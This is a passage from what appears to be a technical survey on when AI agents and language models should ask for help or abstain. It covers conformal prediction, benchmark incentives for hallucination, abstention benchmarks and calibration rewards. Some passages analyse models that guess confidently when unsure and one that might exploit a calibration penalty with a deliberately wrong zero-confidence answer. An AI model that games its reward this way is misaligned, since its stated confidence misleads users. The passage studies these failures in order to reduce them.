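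Developers must also choose the threshold at which the agent asks for help, and they must do so without access to the expert or the new environment. Danesh and colleagues trained a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks, had the fully trained agent act as its expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. But this procedure requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new environment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't construct a suitable weaker agent.

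No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a probability tuned in rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals from the agent's output were significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Trinh and colleagues had found Deep SVDD at least as good in CoinRun. Designers therefore have little basis for choosing a signal without testing it on their own task.

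Danesh and colleagues also trained networks in the test environments to decide when to hand over. In 15 of the 19 environments, networks that saw the raw observations did better than networks that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to do a task by itself doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is useful and easy to extract. If so, a better threshold can't fully solve the problem, because the information has to come through training or from outside the agent.

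They blame the poor results mainly on simple rules that compare one score with a threshold, since the trained networks did substantially better in 10 environments. But those networks had also practised with the expert in the test environments, so the comparison can't show how much a more complex rule would help an agent without that practice.

### Conformal prediction and the two bowls

If a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a planner for such cases. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which options are plausible, and the robot asks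 a person unless there is exactly one plausible option.

Conformal prediction can start from any confidence score. It works as follows, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept:

1. Collect N example scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and mark the right option in each.
2. For each example, compute the score κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option).
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let q be the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up.
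4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine examples, and the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score (one minus the confidence) is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.8, only that option can remain, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

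The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and then the right option has a confidence of at least 0.3. In general,

P(the set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε

The model's confidences don't have to be calibrated. Poorly calibrated ones lower the threshold and enlarge the sets, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the planner still met its target by asking for more help.

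This probability is an average over possible sets of examples, so an unrepresentative set of nine could give a bad threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gave to a right action at any step. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.4. Because 0.4 is above a threshold of 0.3, that threshold keeps the right action at every step. The guarantee applies to the whole task rather than to each step separately.

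Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model had been told. With a target of 75%, the arm completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it worked without help. It asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, while a simpler method tuned to plan equally well asked on 72% of steps and in every trial. Frequent questions were reasonable because the instructions were deliberately incomplete, but a person still had to be present for nearly every task.

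### When the calibration examples no longer apply

The argument about ranks fails when the new scenarios come from a different distribution. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen full of unfamiliar utensils, where the model gives the right option a confidence of 0.3 or more in only half of scenarios. Because the threshold stays at 0.3, the set now contains the right option only 50% of the time. The robot gets no signal that its 80% guarantee no longer holds.

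Some of the resulting failures are harmless, because the person can halt the robot if several options remain and all are wrong. But if the only remaining option is wrong, the robot acts without asking. KnowNo can therefore handle the kinds of ambiguity in its examples, but it doesn't detect that a scenario is new. Adding examples from the new kitchen would restore the guarantee, but someone has to realise they are needed.

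Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only on average across scenarios. If 10% of scenarios involve a fire risk, the robot could fail in all of them and still exceed an 85% success target by succeeding in 95% of the others. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model correctly describes the objects present, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers accurately.

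### A robot arm that asks what an object resembles

In *Adapting by Analogy*, Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot arm a check for unfamiliar scenes. They trained the arm by demonstration to drop pens and markers into a mug, and to sweep crumpled paper one way and M&M sweets the other. At every step, the system compares its policy's features for the current camera images with those from training. If the similarity is too low, it asks an expert which familiar object the new one corresponds to.

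For a pencil, the expert might answer that it matches a pen. The system then finds training scenes in which the arm was in a similar position and a pen lay where the pencil is now. If those scenes lead to conflicting movements, it asks the expert to refine the description. Otherwise it feeds the average features of the best matches to the policy. The policy then handles the pencil as if it were a pen, and the expert doesn't take over the controls.

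With new objects, this raised the success rate by about 76 percentage points in both tasks, over 30 runs each. Without help, the policy had often picked up the new objects for the mug but never dropped them in. Using the policy's own features to choose matches, without an expert, succeeded in a third of runs with new rubbish and in none with new objects for the mug. So features that can trigger a request may still be inadequate for deciding what to do next.

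The requests were also an imprecise sign of novelty. Counting follow-up questions, the arm asked an average of 3.8 times per run about familiar crumpled paper and 5.2 times about unfamiliar corn chips, each with a standard error of more than one request. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a reliable, well-calibrated detector. The system also depends on some familiar movement suiting the new object. If none does, the robot should ask for a demonstration, which they leave to future work.

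### A default that could be cautious

A designer might need no separate detector if a network's usual response to strange inputs were already a cautious one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one constant value. This value is close to the best prediction for someone who can't see the input:

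c* = the constant c that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(c, y_i)

Here L is the training loss and y_i are the correct answers in the training data. For an ordinary classifier, c* gives each label its frequency in training. For squared error, c* is the average answer.

Kang and colleagues observed the drift on eight data sets, including distorted photographs, sketches, skin lesions and product reviews, with several network designs and three loss functions. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily another classifier could tell the new data from the training data. As the two became easier to tell apart, predictions moved closer to c*. For the product reviews, they exaggerated the shift by keeping only the reviews that the network had misclassified.

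They traced the drift to the network's layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that lined up poorly with the weights, so the products shrank from layer to layer and the constants made up more of the output. The constants alone gave a prediction close to c*.

The designer can influence this default by choosing the loss. Suppose a network must predict the points for each of ten equally common labels and for abstaining. A right label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.2, since answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. Always choosing the same label averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so abstaining scores highest under c*. If the network predicts 0.9 points for its best label on a familiar picture,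 abstaining looks better once that prediction has moved about a fifth of the way to −3.5.

On four data sets, a network trained this way abstained more as the pictures became less familiar. It also earned more than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained, and the gap grew as the pictures became less familiar. The standard classifier is a weak comparison, because abstaining is never the correct answer in its training. A classifier with a confidence threshold tuned on familiar data would have been a harder test. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available, but it came fairly close to a classifier whose confidence they calibrated on the unfamiliar pictures.

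The same idea could affect what the warehouse cart does at an amber lamp. Under the original scheme, always driving averages 0.7 points, always calling the operator 0.5 and always stopping 0.3, so a network that predicts these points would tend to drive on amber. If driving on red loses 4 points instead of earning nothing, always driving averages 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and calling becomes the default. The best actions on red and green stay the same. Unlike a penalty for driving on amber, the penalty for driving on red affects training. The designer would need training data that include the points for driving on red, perhaps from a simulator.

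Kang and colleagues report exceptions to the tendency to drift towards c*. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from c*. Blurring photographs of faces moved an age-estimating network's predictions towards c*, but adding speckled noise moved them away. The network predicted higher ages for the noisy photographs, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

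Extreme values may be another exception. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies simple networks with a common type of unit, the ReLU. It proves that when these networks are very large, their predictions approach a straight line as the input moves away from zero in any direction. Such a line can keep rising, which is consistent with the intensive-care models that became more confident about impossible measurements. The theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs of limited size, so it applies better to strange patterns than to enormous numbers.

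Kang and colleagues didn't test agents that take many steps, for which the best constant action may be unsafe. A network also falls back on a cautious default only if the novel input changes its features. The CoinRun agent's features apparently left out the coin, so moving it would do little to shift the agent's output toward that default.

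## Why language models are rewarded for guessing

Kang and colleagues made a classifier more cautious by scoring an abstention above a wrong answer. Most tests of language models score the two the same, so a model that guesses when unsure tends to outscore one that abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, have persisted. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

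### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will make errors even if everything in that text is true. They compare writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors when half the examples come from the training text and half are random errors.

Any language model can do this task. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

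share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that the classifier accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts. The proof is short:

1. Half the examples are valid and half are errors, so twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of training text it rejects plus the share of possible errors it accepts.
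2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces accepted errors at least as often as the second share.
3. The model also produces rejected statements at least as often as the first share, minus δ. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of this output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

Suppose the model must give the birthday of someone it has never read about. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate is one half. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

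Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn them only by reading them. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays would belong to people the model has never met. For N training examples, of which a share s are facts that appear once, Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability at least 99%

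share of answers that are wrong ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 20%, 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, at least 18% of the model's output is wrong. With only a million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%.

This floor applies to a model that imitates its training text well. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the text poorly, so its δ is large. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down together. Later training doesn't have to keep δ small and could teach the model to abstain.

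### Why guessing wins

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero, even at 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show what the models would score if they lost points for each error.

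| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 lost per error | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 lost per error | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Even the other model would have scored higher under either penalty by abstaining on every question, because fewer than half of its answers were right.

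### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) · t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. This is Chow's rule, with the loss for abstaining set to 1 − t times the loss for an error.

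Many exams for people have used such penalties, and so have earlier tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, in which the instructions to the model state the threshold and the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under one threshold and a bold model under another, and developers can argue about which threshold is fair. With an open rubric, the same model can do well at every threshold. For example, a model that is 80% sure should answer at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9. Examiners can check for this behavior by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it for a probability.

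"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding the rubric to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests still reward guessing.

The *Nature* article includes an experiment on existing models, described in the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*. Four leading models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, and every answer is graded with the same prompt. The experiment tests whether models adjust to the instructions they receive. It can't show whether new rubrics would change how developers train models, because the models it tests are already trained.

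### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

A model can also face a question that nobody could answer as asked. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had unknown answers, false premises, missing context or unclear intent. Others depended on personal opinion or concerned events after the model's training. For three of the data sets, the researchers deleted information needed to solve mathematics and science problems.

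The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

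Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where such training raises accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on some data sets. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

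The clearest link between scoring and abstention comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training. Abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewards correct answers that a program can verify. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward caused this, but they did not test a version that gave credit for abstaining. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

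All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the direct comparison covers only two pairs. The Decoder reports later tests by Fan and colleagues in which larger models hallucinated less. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and reasoning helped somewhat. Those tests measured false statements, so a model could improve on them by knowing more, without getting better at declining unanswerable questions.

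### A signal that arrives too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why they answer unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it computes a raw score for each possible first word or word fragment. The researchers took the highest score among the words and fragments that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that begin an abstention. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

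The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models therefore had information about unanswerability that they didn't fully use. By contrast, the CoinRun agent's features seemed to leave out the coin.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial between 0 and 1 to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and each MLP sublayer (a part that processes the information at each word separately). They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every dial towards 1, and in another towards 0. The parts whose dials resisted the push formed the "circuit", a median of 5.2% of all parts. The parts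 that promoted abstaining were mostly in later layers than those that promoted answering, often too late to reverse the margin.

When the researchers amplified the models' answering parts up to threefold, answers to unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstaining parts reduced these answers to 20%, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 32% to 42%. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

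Surprisingly, removing the answering parts made the models more likely to answer, with 31.7% of decisions switching from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switching in the other direction. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. The label "answering part" is therefore imprecise, and the account of an early push followed by a late correction is incomplete.

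The information is still useful. A small network that took the circuit's activity as input was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two data sets not used in its training, the average gain was 7 percentage points. Training the network required questions already labelled as answerable or not, and the study doesn't cover answerable questions that the model gets wrong, such as those about obscure birthdays.

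### How often the newest models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Models work without web search, and their instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty for t = 0.5. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

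wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score is only 46, so it must be wrong on about 22% of all questions. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its figures imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, so it answers fewer correctly than Fable but guesses far less.

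Net scores have risen quickly. On the earlier question set, the best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025, for Claude 4.1 Opus, to 33 by about April 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A later edition of the same page lists 44 for GPT-6 Astra. The most accurate model in April, GPT-5.5, got 57% right but had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026).

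A model with little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question. The lowest rate on the later page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

### How much scoring explains

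Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy when abstentions earn nothing. This doesn't show that benchmarks made today's models guess, and OpenAI itself grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks can affect models only through developers, who choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or through training rewards that work like the benchmarks. The last stage of Tülu 3's training, which rewarded correct answers, fits this account. But abstention on questions whose context lacked necessary information had already fallen sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few such questions. If so, better examples might help even if benchmarks stayed the same.

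The variation between models also suggests that accuracy-based leaderboards don't force developers to build models that guess. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in the same month under much the same leaderboards, yet their hallucination rates are 4% and about 69%. But AA-Omniscience is itself a leaderboard that penalises errors, so the recent progress may show that such penalties reduce guessing. The published scores can't separate these explanations, because nobody has trained otherwise identical models for the two kinds of leaderboard.

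Models also guess when instructed that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. With this instruction in its prompt, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. A habit of guessing learned in training could persist despite the instruction, so this result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues. But it suggests that adding an open rubric to the prompt will achieve little unless developers also train models under it.

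Even with a penalty for wrong answers, an overconfident model still answers when it should abstain. The penalty gives its developer a reason to correct the model's confidence, for instance by training with calibration rewards, but the correction may hold only for questions like those in training. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate source of errors. Their example is a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly.

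## Training language models to report calibrated confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked language models to judge whether their own answers were true, and found that large models could partly predict this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but much less well after the training that followed. Researchers have since tried to make calibration part of the reward.

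### A reward for confidence as well as correctness

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, which creates the same incentive to guess as most benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

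R = z − (q − z)²

In RLCR, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q², where q is the model's stated confidence. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, which would lose 1 point under this reward. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence, which loses 0.0625 points.

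A model might try to exploit the penalty by giving an answer that is surely wrong, such as a blank, with zero confidence. That answer is perfectly calibrated, but it earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns an average reward of 0.01, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. Without the correctness term, the averages would be −0.09 and −0.25, and leaving the answer blank would be better.

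*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects such rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Suppose that after the model states its confidence q, an examiner draws a threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t). If q is above t, the model's answer counts, earning 1 point if it is right and losing t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong. Otherwise the model abstains and scores 0. The average score over t equals the RLCR reward.

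### Which scoring rules work

Damani and colleagues prove their result for other scoring rules too. Let S(q, z) be the penalty under a proper scoring rule and λ the points for a right answer. Because the rule is proper, honest confidence is best for any given answer. The expected reward with honest confidence is

W(p) = λp − p · S(p, 1) − (1 − p) · S(p, 0)

and its slope is

W′(p) = λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0))

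The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability, as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Any scoring rule for which the difference has an upper limit works with a large enough λ. For the logarithmic score no λ is large enough, because the difference, ln((1 − p)/p), grows without limit as p approaches zero.

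The theorem identifies the best policy for the reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It covers confidence in a single answer, not in a task of many steps, and gives no guarantee for questions unlike those in training.

Tan and colleagues tested rewards that break the condition. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two separate paragraphs. When the reward consisted only of a Brier or logarithmic penalty, with no points for correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero on every data set.

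Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty had more varied effects. The expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p, the chance of a right answer, is between 0 and 50%, so a deliberate wrong answer then scores better than a real attempt. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, accuracy was 9.6% on hard questions and 53.0% on easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% under the ordinary reward. The model gave almost no right answers on a difficult set of mathematics problems, but its accuracy hardly changed on an easier set. With the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of ordinary training on all four data sets.

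Rewards that meet the condition can still differ in how they penalize small errors. Under RLCR, reporting a confidence 0.2 too high or too low loses 0.04 points on average. One alternative gives q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. If the true chance is 50%, reporting 70% then loses 0.055 points on average, while reporting 30% loses 0.032. Reporting the true chance still gives the highest average reward, but a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues found that models generally became less overconfident under rewards of this kind.

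### Results on familiar and unseen tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to notice when information was missing. They also trained a separate copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). The unseen tasks are six other sets of questions for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

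| Training data | Method | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE, familiar task | Accuracy, unseen tasks | ECE, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
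| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers prompted the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

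A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On unseen tasks its ECE rose to 0.24, not far above RLCR's 0.21, but it was worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How much of the calibration transfers

The averages hide large differences between the unseen tasks. These are the results for the HotpotQA models:

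| Unseen task | RLCR accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, ordinary RL | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
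| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR's calibration was best on tasks of medium difficulty. On SimpleQA, most of its error must be overconfidence, because a model that is right 12% of the time can't be underconfident by more than 12 points on average. By the same reasoning, most of its error on CommonsenseQA must be underconfidence. Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinary model's good result on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence. The model reports 85% to 100% confidence on every task, and it is usually right on this one.

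RLCR may therefore have taught the model a general level of confidence that suits HotpotQA. Even a model with the same accuracies that reported 50% for every answer would have an average ECE of 0.23 on these six tasks, close to RLCR's 0.21. But RLCR's average Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% always gets. Its average AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for any constant confidence. The model had therefore also carried over some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

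RLCR's confidences could also contradict each other. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unseen question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A follow-up paper, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to list several different answers with a confidence for each. If only one answer can be right, the format rules require the confidences to add up to at most 100%. However, the model's first answer was sometimes worse than that of a single-answer RLCR model. On a medical task, it was an acceptable diagnosis 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model.

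### Targets based on how much the answers vary

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and compared a Brier reward with one based on entropy. They found that calibration from the Brier reward did not transfer to GSM8K at all.

| Method | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
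|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, with written reflection | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based targets | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

To compute the targets, the researchers sample several answers to each training question and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then build a matrix of the similarities between answers and scale it so that its eigenvalues v_i add up to 1. The entropy is

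H = −Σ v_i · ln(v_i)

If ten sampled answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If five share one meaning and the other five share an unrelated one, H is ln 2, or 0.69. If all ten are unrelated, H is ln 10, or 2.30. Using questions with known answers, the researchers fit a curve that converts H into a probability of being wrong. The model then receives a higher reward the closer its stated uncertainty is to that probability.

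The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.20 on GSM8K, compared with 0.22 before training. So in both studies, training with a Brier reward on factual questions did little to improve calibration on school mathematics. RLCR's large improvements were on other unseen tasks. Jenane and colleagues used only one of these tasks, TriviaQA, and it was part of their training data.

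The set-ups also differed. RLCR trained a model to answer and to judge its answers at the same time, and updated all its weights. Jenane and colleagues fixed the answers first and rewarded only the stated uncertainty. They trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) and asked for only a sentence or two of reflection. Their training questions came without supporting paragraphs, whereas RLCR's training included some of these paragraphs and left out others.

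The learning algorithms may also differ. Both teams used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. The usual version also divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues removed this division. Jenane and colleagues describe their rewards only as "group-normalized", which leaves it unclear whether they kept it.

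If they kept the division by the spread, it could have distorted the Brier reward. Suppose a model gets 70% of some questions right but can't tell which. Under the Brier score, each right answer pushes its confidence q up in proportion to 1 − q, and each wrong answer pushes it down in proportion to q. These effects balance at q = 0.7. With fixed answers, the responses in a group are either all right or all wrong, and dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward pushes about equally strong. Upward pushes are more common, so q moves towards 1. Entropy-based targets would suffer less from this, because they are already probabilities between 0 and 1.

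The low ECE of the entropy-trained model is promising but hard to interpret. Its AUROC on GSM8K was almost the same as the Brier-trained model's, so the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well and differed mainly in their levels of confidence. Jenane and colleagues tested only one unseen task and didn't report the model's accuracy on it, so it is unclear whether the entropy-trained model adjusted its confidence to the new task or its usual confidence level happened to suit GSM8K.

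### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried to improve transfer by having the model also state a confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract one of two further penalties from the RLCR reward:

λ₁(q − r)² for a right answer, or λ₂r² for a wrong one

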